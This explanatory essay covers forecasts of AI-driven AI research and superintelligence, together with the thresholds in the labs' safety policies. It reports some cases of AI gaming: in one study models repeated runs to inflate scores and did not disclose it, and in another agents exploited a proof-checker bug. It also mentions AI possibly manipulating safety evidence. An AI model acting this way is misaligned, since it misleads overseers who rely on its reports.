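Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, think organisation matters more than the individual system. They call the idea that one mind will improve itself to godlike intelligence "almost certainly wrong". They attribute earlier jumps in intelligence to new forms of social life. Primates became more intelligent as their groups grew, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and law let institutions plan beyond any member's lifetime. They give the example of a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without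 understanding what the accounting system did for the whole economy. They expect the next jump to come from billions of people working with even more AI agents. They want developers to put as much effort into institutions for agents, with fixed roles and rules like those of a courtroom, as into the agents themselves.

Part of their evidence comes from an earlier study, in which they found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, each worked through hard problems in something like an internal debate between several points of view. Encouraging this debate improved accuracy. Models also debated more in this way when developers rewarded them only for correct answers.

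This evidence is a problem for the wider argument because it shows that a single system can hold the debate by itself. A society of agents that outperformed every human organisation would also be a superintelligence by the usual definitions. The argument would count against a fast transition only if that society depended on people, because people and their institutions change slowly. Evans and colleagues expect people to stay involved but give little reason to think the agents would perform worse without them.

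### How extra labour could produce more capable systems

A large workforce can also make its successors more capable. The clearest example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. A neural network suggested promising moves, and a search program looked ahead from them and often found a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to suggest the better move immediately. Better suggestions helped the next search find still better moves, and the system passed the best human players without any change to its basic design.

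Language models that train on their own successful attempts improve in a similar way. The million physicists could too, if their rare good ideas were used to train the next million. Genewein and colleagues compare this to human culture, which has made people far more capable through books, tools and teaching, while human genes changed much more slowly. The method requires a way to tell good work from bad.

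A company can also use more efficient software to train a better model instead of running more copies of the old one. By the figures that Cunningham and colleagues used, nine doublings of algorithmic efficiency would add about 40 points to a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or two and a half times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Between those two models, AI went from giving engineers no proven benefit to writing most of a leading company's code, so a gain of 40 points could greatly change what AI can do. But nobody knows what score would correspond to superintelligence, and an index built from tests may miss the abilities that are hardest to test.

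### Mathematics and AI research

Mathematics is hard to fit into a simple view of how superintelligence will arrive. In 2026, besides the Navier–Stokes proof, AI produced a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum speed-ups. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, followed in November. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, writes that this proof and a report on AI speeding up AI research alarmed many people in the industry.

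These results are strong evidence that AI trained on human work can go beyond it. They also show that AI can become superhuman in a difficult field without becoming superhuman in general. But computers can check mathematical proofs more completely than they can check AI research.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested the part of AI research that is hard to check. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 worth of model use and chips for experiments to write their own papers on these questions, which the researchers then graded. The agents did all the engineering without help, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, and the researchers clearly rejected both.

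The agents started with ideas close to those of the human researchers, but they tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Other AI systems reviewed the drafts at the agents' request, never recommended acceptance, and identified many of the problems that the human graders found later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A lack of feedback therefore explains only part of their failure, because they also made poor use of the feedback they had.

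Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew that AI had written the work, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol went wrong in much the same ways, so the problem wasn't limited to one model. Companies have since released stronger models.

AI agents sometimes fail even when they have a clear score to improve. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a training method. Epoch compared the results with a human-devised method from a recent paper that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after an adjustment for how much it slowed training. Fable 5 achieved none of the gain. Both models repeated almost identical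 training runs so that luck would raise their scores, and neither reported this properly.

Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still didn't match it, which suggests that good ideas were hard to carry out as well as to find. Owen and Bye also say that progress has been exceptionally fast and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

OpenAI's own figures vary widely between kinds of research work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, or running finished models. Such code is presumably easy to check because it either works or doesn't, so ease of checking can't explain all of the unevenness.

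If these weaknesses last, faster AI research might first produce systems that are superhuman at mathematics, coding and parts of model-building but worse than good professionals at choosing what to do. Such systems could transform science without being superintelligent, if superintelligence means being better than humans at nearly all intellectual work.

### Whether uneven progress will last

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make this part of a broader position, which they set out when they founded a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They hold four main views:

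- Advanced AI is a transformative technology that could bring broad benefits.
- The speed at which people and organisations change will limit how fast society changes, more than the speed of progress in AI.
- Institutions provide stability in a turbulent period, but they need serious reform.
- Society needs many defences against the risks of AI. Making AI systems behave as intended is only one of them, and the most neglected is resilience, the ability to withstand harm.

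The "missing quadrant" is the part of a chart for people who take seriously both AI's power to transform society and the obstacles to its effects. Kapoor and colleagues hold this view and think too few others do. Many chief executives of AI companies take only the power seriously and expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. Some of the industry's harshest critics share that assumption, so they concentrate on slowing AI down. Other people take only the obstacles seriously and try to protect existing jobs and rules.

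Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Enthusiasts predict that superintelligence will quickly cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials are an obstacle, but ask whether computer simulation or different regulation could make them faster.

Most of this position is about what happens after very capable AI exists. A superintelligence could be working in a data centre while hospitals still ran ten-year trials, so slow social change doesn't contradict the fifth premise. *AI as Normal Technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, counts even electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the label doesn't imply small effects. Narayanan, Kapoor and Bommasani now expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take recursive self-improvement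 seriously enough to plan regular tests for it.

Their real challenge to the premise is the claim that the gap is growing. So far, their main evidence is the experiment with the two NeurIPS questions, which Kapoor and Narayanan helped to run. It found a wide gap in mid-2026, but it measured only one generation of models, so it can't show that the gap is growing.

Developers may be able to narrow the gap by making more kinds of work checkable, for example by training AI judges on experts' opinions. AI research also has a final check, because a company eventually finds out whether its next model is better. But that result comes only every few months and reflects thousands of decisions, so it gives little guidance about any one of them.

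Genewein and colleagues add that checking gets harder as AI improves. People can't reliably grade work that is better than anything they can produce, and a strong system will find whatever faults an automatic grader has. They describe a study in which AI agents took part in a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a difficult problem with a trivial one. Some agents copied the trick, while others objected and tried to alert the organisers. If the grader is unreliable, the loop could produce systems that score ever higher without becoming much more intelligent.

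### Abilities that need slow feedback

Einstein's theory also predicted that the Sun bends starlight by a particular amount. Astronomers first confirmed this during an eclipse in 1919, and more thinking could not have made the eclipse happen sooner. Much of science depends on waiting for events in the same way. Genewein and colleagues point out that chemical reactions take time to run, and that no computer can simulate a new organism or the weather accurately for long. Learning to run a company or negotiate a treaty may depend on social feedback that takes years to arrive.

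However, a superintelligence only has to outperform human organisations, which have to wait for the same eclipses and trials. It could get ahead by choosing better experiments, running more of them at once and learning from records that no human team has time to read. Ten thousand copies could each conduct a negotiation and pool what they learned. These methods wouldn't help much where the result of a single decision takes ten years to appear, so AI might be slow to surpass people in those areas. Even there, the delay would limit what AI could achieve in the world more than how well it could reason.

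Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the DeepMind report, suggests a deeper limit called the "abstraction barrier". Today's models learn concepts such as force and gravity from human writing, after people have already worked them out from experience. Genewein and colleagues think it highly unlikely that a modern model trained on just as much text, but with only the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton, could reason its way to general relativity. If they are right, AI may be very good at combining existing concepts but need slow contact with the physical world to form new ones.

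Nobody can run that experiment as described, because far too little writing survives from before Newton. It also sets a standard that no person at the time could have met, since humanity took more than two centuries after Newton to reach general relativity. The 2026 proofs show that AI can find arguments that mathematicians had missed for decades, but they answer questions that people had already posed. Genewein and colleagues think that large groups of AI systems might still reach superintelligence even if the barrier holds for single systems.

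### How much room software has to improve

The loop would also stop short of superintelligence if present software were already close to the best possible. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill roughly estimated how much software could still improve by comparing AI training with human learning. They estimated that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations and assumed that training a future model, which they called GPT-6, would take 10^29. If the two ended up equally capable, human learning would be 100,000 times more efficient.

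Human learning isn't the upper limit either, because people spend little of their lives in focused study, often learn from poor material, and have brains that had to evolve to fit inside a skull and run on food. Davidson and colleagues guess that these factors leave room for a further 10,000-fold to trillion-fold improvement.

The assumption of 10^29 operations now looks too high, because Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26. The table shows how the estimate changes if 10^26 operations are enough to train a system as capable as a person.

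| | Training takes 10^29 operations | Training takes 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement needed to match human learning | 100,000 times | 100 times |
| Further improvement possible beyond human learning | 10^4 to 10^12 times | 10^4 to 10^12 times |
| Total room for improvement | 10^9 to 10^17 times | 10^6 to 10^14 times |
| Middle of the range | 10^13 times | 10^10 times |

Training costs have fallen, so developers have already used up some of the room for improvement. But the lowest figure in the second column, a millionfold improvement, is about 20 doublings, more than twice as many as in the 17-month example. A ceiling just above present systems therefore looks unlikely on these numbers.

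The numbers are guesses, especially the estimate of how much more efficiently than humans software could learn. The human figure also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain over hundreds of millions of years. If AI training also has to supply some of what evolution provided, software can't get as close to the efficiency of a human lifetime, and the possible gain is smaller. The estimate is again about efficiency, so a millionfold gain might produce minds far beyond Einstein's, or it might mostly make competent AI physicists very cheap.

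If software improvements reached their limit first, AI could keep improving through better hardware, though more slowly. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate that current types of chips could become about 200 times more energy-efficient, and they think entirely new designs might allow a gain of more than a millionfold.

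## Forecasts of the time from automated AI research to superintelligence

People who expect superintelligence "soon" count from different starting points. Ajeya Cotra's extrapolation to superintelligence within a year starts from today. Most other forecasts start when AI takes over AI research, or at least the coding, and put superintelligence a few months to a few years later. Chan and colleagues' 17-month example also starts there, but it ends when progress is ten times faster, not at superintelligence.

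A date for superintelligence therefore depends on when AI will automate AI research and how long superintelligence would take after that. The claim is about the length of that gap, so someone who doesn't expect automation until 2045 still accepts it if they expect superintelligence six months later. A person could also expect automation next year and reject the claim because they don't expect superintelligence until 2060.

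In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode, the forecaster Eli Lifland gave a median date of about 2032 for AI taking over coding and 2035 for AI matching top experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. Those dates are about three years apart, but Lifland's median for the time between the two milestones was only about 1.25 years. Subtracting one published date from another therefore doesn't give the forecaster's view of the gap.

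Subtracting a forecaster's median date for automated AI research from their median date for superintelligence can give a different answer from their median forecast of the time between the two. Suppose a forecaster thinks automating AI research is equally likely to take 2, 4 or 10 years, and getting from there to superintelligence is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 10. The medians for the two steps are 4 and 2 years. If all nine combinations are equally likely, the median total is 11 years, because five of them include a 10-year step and so take at least 11 years. Subtracting the median dates would therefore give a gap of 7 years, although the forecaster's median for the gap is 2.

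### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) is the most detailed public study of the second question that relies on measured returns to research. Davidson and Houlden start with AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which gives the company 900 times as much research labour. They assume that the number of chips stays fixed and that nobody pauses the work for safety or legal checks. They then estimate how many years of progress, at the 2020 to 2024 pace, better software alone would produce in one year.

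The first of the model's four inputs is the initial speed-up in software progress when AI takes over the research. Five AI researchers had estimated that overall progress would be 2 to 20 times faster, which implies roughly a tenfold speed-up in software. Other methods gave 15 to 28 times. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 because weaker AI systems will already have made some of the easy improvements. METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace before full automation supports the lower figure.

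The second input is r, the returns to research effort, here adjusted for the fixed supply of chips. Davidson and Houlden started from the estimate of 1.4 for image recognition and raised it to 4, because better training also makes models more capable and developers keep improving models after pretraining. They then lowered it to 3 because researchers would have no new chips for experiments, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer look for algorithms that suit ever larger amounts of hardware. Finally, they lowered it to 1.2 because returns will probably worsen before AI takes over the research.

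Each adjustment is a judgement, and the resulting r is close enough to 1 that changing any of them could push it below 1. For example, the adjustment from 4 to 3 is a cut of only a quarter, but Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb, in which labour counts for 55% of research, would imply a cut of almost half and leave r below 1.

The third input is how far software can improve before it reaches a limit, measured in years of progress at the recent pace. The fourth, p, describes how much faster progress becomes when more researchers work in parallel. Each doubling of software then takes:

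next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Software had been doubling every three months by the study's measure, so with an eightfold speed-up, the first doubling takes about 11 days. With r at 1.2 and p at 0.3, the next doubling takes about 3% less time. But r falls by a fixed amount with each doubling and reaches zero at the limit, so progress eventually slows.

The table uses Davidson and Houlden's rule to compare the inputs, which they don't rank themselves. It changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their medians. With every input at its median, software doubles about 35 times in the first year. Davidson and Houlden assume that software produced half of recent progress, so eight doublings of software equal one year of overall progress, and 35 doublings equal 4.4 years.

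| Input | Low, median and high values | Years of progress in the first year, low value | Years of progress in the first year, high value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to research effort (r) | 0.4, 1.2, 3.6 | 1.0 | 11 (reaches the limit) |
| Initial speed-up | 2, 8, 32 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Distance to the limit, in years of progress | 6, 11, 16 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| Gain from parallel labour (p) | 0.15, 0.3, 0.6 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

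The returns to research effort matter most, followed by the initial speed-up. The distance to the limit matters more in the fastest cases, where software gets close to it within the year.

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from these ranges. They concluded there was about a 60% chance of at least three years of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of at least ten. They put the chances of the same progress within four months at about 40% and 10%. They think 30 years of progress in one year would require a major new approach to AI.

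For comparison, OpenAI took three years to get from GPT-2 to the first ChatGPT model, and about three more to get to its reasoning model o3. But the forecast progress would start from AI that could already do AI research.

Adding the time needed to retrain models barely changes these results, because retraining also makes any later slowdown in the simulation more gradual. A version in which AI gradually takes over AI research has a larger effect, raising the chance of ten years of progress in one year from 17% to 32%. This is mainly because it starts earlier, when software has more room to improve and returns are higher. The 20% figure therefore depends considerably on where the simulation begins. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its exact numbers.

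### The milestones in AI 2027

In April 2025, Lifland's organisation, AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the arrival of superintelligence. AI takes over coding in March 2027 in the story, and becomes superintelligent that December. In *Takeoff Forecast*, one of the supplements, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) divide the time between these events into steps. For each step, they estimate how long human researchers would need without AI's help, and how much AI would speed up the work.

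| Milestone | What the AI can do | Time to the next milestone with human researchers only | Speed-up from AI | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Do the best coder's work on AI research, 30 times faster and in many copies | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 times | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Do the best researcher's whole job, with the same speed and numbers | 19 years | 25 times | July 2027 |
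| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceed the best researcher by twice as much as the best exceeds the median | 95 years | 250 times | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence | Exceed the best professional by a similar margin at every intellectual task | None | 2,000 times | April 2028 |

At 25 times the human pace, 19 years of work would take about nine months. But the speed-up rises towards 250 during that work, so the median date for the next milestone is four months later. In total, AI would do more than a century of human research in about 13 months.

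Very little evidence supports the human-only times. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% range runs from 2.3 to 380 years for the 19-year estimate, and from 2.4 to a million years for the 95-year estimate. Lifland told AXRP that the method's biggest weakness was that it was hard even to know how to ask about these times. The speed-up estimates have somewhat better support because they draw on surveys of AI researchers, but those researchers were also guessing about systems that nobody had built.

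Davidson and Houlden very roughly estimate that a superintelligent AI researcher is six years of progress beyond the system they start with, and that superintelligence at everything might be another four years of progress beyond that. On that scale, *AI 2027*'s forecast amounts to ten years of progress in 13 months. Davidson and Houlden's model gives about a 20% chance of faster progress than that.

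When all four inputs are set to their medians, software alone produces the first six years of progress in a little over two years, but in practice it never produces ten years of progress. More or better chips, which the model leaves out, would have to supply the rest. Davidson and Houlden's model is therefore much stronger evidence for a large acceleration than for superintelligence within a year.

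### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues replaced their original method with AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). It starts from an "automated coder", AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. This is a lower bar than the superhuman coder of *AI 2027*, because a superhuman coder must also be far faster and more numerous than the people it replaces. The new model also accounts for growth in computing power.

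The model treats coding and research taste separately. Faster coding helps less and less because there aren't enough chips to run the experiments. Lifland recalled on AXRP that even unlimited coding labour would make research only about 15 times faster. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable, so Lifland expects that any very fast explosion would come mostly from improvements in taste.

When software becomes ten times more efficient, AI's better taste multiplies the value of its experiments by 10^M, but the next tenfold gain requires 10^β times as much accumulated research. Taste alone can therefore keep progress accelerating if M is greater than β, which is similar to testing whether r is above 1.

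To estimate M, AI Futures Project asked people how much better the best researchers' taste is than the typical researcher's, and looked at how quickly AI had passed through the range of human ability in other fields. With Lifland's median values, M is too low for improvements in taste alone to make each doubling of AI's contribution to research faster than the last. Each doubling would take 20% longer, whereas in *AI 2027* each took about 30% less time. Doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations.

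Growth in computing power could still lead to superintelligence, but less quickly. The model gave a 26% chance of superintelligence within a year of the automated coder and a 43% chance within three years. Lifland raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's help with making chips and because companies with plentiful AI labour could choose research that needs fewer chips. On AXRP, Lifland gave a median of two years, with a one in five chance of more than about ten.

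These figures are more cautious than those in *AI 2027*, but they still depend heavily on judgement. Kokotajlo wrote that he trusted the model less on this question than on when AI would automate coding. He also thought disputes about how to model the period after automation mattered more than evidence about particular inputs.

Critics have concentrated on the first question. Lifland credits Peter Johnson and the pseudonymous writer titotal with finding real problems in the original forecast of when AI would automate coding. One of its assumptions was that if AI doubled research productivity, progress would stay twice as fast even as ideas got harder to find. Correcting this and other assumptions about AI's early help with research made the forecast date about two years later.

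The new model has its own weaknesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that it has 33 parameters, and that changing one of them, which describes whether each doubling of METR's time horizon is easier than the last, can move the forecast for the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters, so it is easier to understand but leaves more out.

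### How 2026 compares with AI 2027

AI Futures Project revised its forecasts again in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had been surprised by how fast AI agents were improving at coding.

In a later update to its forecast, AI Futures Project included the time needed to train a model before its improvements can help with research. This made very fast transitions from automated AI research to superintelligence less likely. Preliminary results from another group, P-Zero Research, suggested that Claude Opus 5 was as good as human experts at judging research on tasks with checkable answers. Lifland then raised his estimate of how quickly AI acquires research taste, which made fast transitions more likely.

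According to the same update, events so far were moving at about 70% to 90% of the pace in the *AI 2027* story. An estimate earlier in the year had put this at roughly 65%. At 75% of the story's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027.

The story was fairly accurate about the growth of AI coding and the gap between Chinese and American models. It predicted a gap of about six months, and one analysis estimated seven. It wrongly predicted that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026. AI had also sped up research less than the story predicted.

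This is a fairly good record for a detailed story, and it makes early automation more plausible. But it is very weak evidence about how long it would take to get from automation to superintelligence, because the story's superhuman coder doesn't arrive until March 2027. A forecaster could be right about everything before then and still be wrong by decades about the 95 years of human research in the last step.

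### What AI researchers expect

The forecasters who build these models are a small group, and several of them review one another's work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) sought a wider range of views for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They invited 182 researchers and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

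The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI "faster and better than the last time", until the process sustains itself without people. They didn't ask how many months or years this would take. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Limited computing power came up in 11 interviews and limited data in five. Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI.

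Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, whereas academics more often saw major obstacles. Company researchers had seen more of the recent progress, but they also had financial reasons to believe in it. Some academics said that taking an intelligence explosion seriously could damage their reputations. The sample was small, and people with strong views may have been more likely to agree to an interview. The interviews are therefore better evidence of why researchers disagree than of how many hold each view.

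Large surveys mostly collect forecasts of dates. AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of thousands of published AI researchers in which the median date for unaided machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047. The median date for all human occupations becoming fully automatable was 2116. A machine that outperforms people at every task could do every job, so the two dates shouldn't be almost 70 years apart. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows how much such forecasts can depend on the wording of the question. Even the later date doesn't contradict a forecast that AI will automate AI research in 2028, since AI could do that job long before it could do every other job.

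### Differences in definitions and in substance

Differences in definitions explain much of the disagreement between survey answers, but less of the disagreement between models. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecast, the gap is four months shorter if it starts at the superhuman researcher instead of the superhuman coder, and another five months shorter if it ends at the superintelligent AI researcher instead of full superintelligence. But even when the start and end points are fixed, their 80% range for the gap runs from three months to more than 70 years.

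Most of that range comes from uncertainty about premises 3 to 5. The third premise matters most in Davidson and Houlden's model, where changing only the returns to research effort raises the first year's progress from one year's worth to 11 years' worth. The fourth explains why the AI Futures Model predicts smaller gains from unlimited coding labour than from better research taste, and why allowing for training time made its fastest outcomes less likely. The fifth matters most in the last step of *AI 2027*, where AI that is already superintelligent at AI research has to become superintelligent at everything else. The forecasters estimate that this step could take human researchers between a few years and a million years.

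Better definitions would make the forecasts easier to compare but wouldn't narrow these ranges much. Lifland thinks the most useful missing measurement is how quickly AI's research taste improves as models become more generally capable. Researchers could measure this by having successive models predict the results of experiments before anyone runs them.

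## How companies and lawmakers define the threshold

Policies that require companies or governments to act when AI starts speeding up AI research need a threshold for action. The threshold can measure ability (what a system can do), automation (how much of the researchers' work it can take over) or speed (how much faster AI is improving). A company can test a model's ability before putting the model to work. Speed is closest to what the claim that superintelligence could follow quickly predicts, but it is hard to measure until progress has already sped up.

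### Three companies' definitions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, and it took effect on 8 July. It gives two ways of reaching the threshold for automated research and development. One is automation: Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five. The other is speed, which Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration". This has three conditions:

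- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the baseline rate. The new rate must be twice what the company would expect without much help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it has seen over at least three generations of models without such help.
- Automated research or engineering is a plausible cause of much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
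- If the trend continues, it seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two ordinary years of progress in one year. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in an ordinary year, so their combined effect grows ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9). If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three ordinary years of improvement in one, as in Cotra's calculation. A company whose researchers had become only twice as productive would be well short of that.

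The July version also settled an internal question about whether the threshold is met when help from AI only keeps progress at its old pace, perhaps during a chip shortage that would otherwise have slowed it. Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, even though AI would be contributing a great deal, because a steady pace gives no reason to expect acceleration. The company wrote that it wants the threshold to capture "the onset of dramatic recursive self-improvement" and admitted that this "has proven difficult to operationalize".

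Anthropic's earlier attempts support that. It added a threshold for AI research in October 2024 and split it in March 2025 into two levels, one for automating entry-level research and one for dramatic acceleration. In February 2026 it rewrote the whole policy and described the threshold as compressing two years of progress into one. Readers couldn't tell whether "progress" meant AI capabilities or researchers' productivity, so in April Anthropic specified that it meant capabilities. The current policy has no level for entry-level work, though Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds that are easier to measure.

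The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for what it calls AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. "Critical" means full automation of AI research, and OpenAI gives two signs of it. One is an agent that is a superhuman research scientist. The other is that a new generation of models takes a fifth of the time that the same progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. At that speed, the step from o1 to o3, two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, would take about four weeks.

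The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has separate levels for acceleration and automation. Its acceleration level covers models whose use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past, but the company puts no number on "substantially". Its automation level covers models that can do all the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a similar cost.

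The same speed-up could therefore cross one company's threshold but not another's. If AI made models improve three times as fast at all three companies, Anthropic would have crossed its threshold, provided it expected the acceleration to continue. OpenAI would still be short of the fivefold speed-up it treats as a sign, and Google DeepMind would have to decide whether a threefold speed-up was substantial. The baselines also differ. If nostalgebraist is right that OpenAI's models had already begun improving twice as fast in 2024, five times the 2024 pace could be as much as ten times the pace before that.

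OpenAI's "High" level is much easier to reach. OpenAI now reports having an automated "research intern," which sounds a lot like a capable research engineer.

### Who decides, and what they then have to do

At all three companies, the people who decide whether a model has crossed the threshold work for the company that built it.

| Level | What it measures | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
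| Anthropic: automated research | Automation, or a doubling of speed | Chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy | Security projects, monitoring of internal work, tests of the models' behaviour, and reports with outside review |
| OpenAI: High | Ability as an assistant | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group | Stronger security |
| OpenAI: Critical | Superhuman ability, or a fivefold speed-up | The same | No further development until suitable safeguards are specified |
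| Google DeepMind: acceleration | Speed, with no figure | Internal safety councils | Stronger security, and a safety case for large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind: automation | Automation | The same | The same, with stricter security |

A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI's Critical level has the strictest consequence but is the hardest to reach. The company also reserves the right to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

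Under Anthropic's rules, the chief executive and the responsible officer decide whether to go ahead, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. But both bodies must approve the decision if the company believes that AI developers together are creating a high level of risk, and justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that its own models add little to that risk.

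According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development and release if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic dropped that general commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

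The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company plans to keep and centralise records of all its critical AI development, and to have AI search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. Its recommendations for the industry go much further, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Under these recommendations, for example, a developer should be able to show that even a malicious chief executive couldn't use its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also treat its own safety evidence with suspicion, because AI systems may have produced much of it and could have manipulated it.

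Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations. It will delay if necessary when it has or is about to have a model that crosses the research threshold, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will also delay if necessary to match competitors when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risks are contained. Neither kind of evidence looks easy to obtain, since OpenAI also reports rapid progress. Anthropic says it may pause in other circumstances, but it doesn't promise to.

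### How Anthropic came to cross its threshold

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but said ruling out a crossing was becoming harder and more subjective. Its usual tests no longer helped because the models did too well on them. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

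METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low but found Anthropic's evidence for this inadequate. For instance, Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it, which the speed test now covers.

Anthropic's next risk report appeared in August and covered models the company had by 15 July, including an unreleased system called Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident about this model than in earlier reports, again because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. But Anthropic said publicly that the speed-up was still below twofold.

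The private version was less definite. Anthropic thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to Brinsa. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

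A threshold at exactly two makes the difference between 1.97 and 2 look important, even though nobody can measure it. Even METR's later measurement was far too uncertain to tell 1.97 from 2. Anthropic's public statement may have been literally correct, but it left out how close the company thought it was to the threshold.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, found it plausible that the July models had already crossed what METR called Anthropic's "early warning threshold". METR also agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from those models were low. Zinner (2026) writes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic hadn't crossed the threshold by July. METR's finding therefore shows that Anthropic couldn't rule out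 a crossing, but it doesn't establish that the company had missed one.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so it also had to describe the risks to investors. Zinner traces how the wording changed over two weeks:

| Date of filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had failed to notice one until afterwards in the past, and might be about to meet the threshold |
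| 10 November | It had met the threshold |

The last of these filings based the decision on Anthropic's expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. The day before, Anthropic had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and said it didn't think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the speed test applies to a trend, which can meet the threshold before any single model does.

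It makes sense to let expectations count because test scores show how fast a company was improving its models some months ago, and a company that waited for conclusive scores could be well past the threshold before it acted. But outsiders can't check an expectation without seeing the forecasts behind it, and Anthropic's redactions kept METR from describing the company's forecasts for future models. The filing also omits the size and date of the expected speed-up and the models that would cause it.

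### What changed after the crossing

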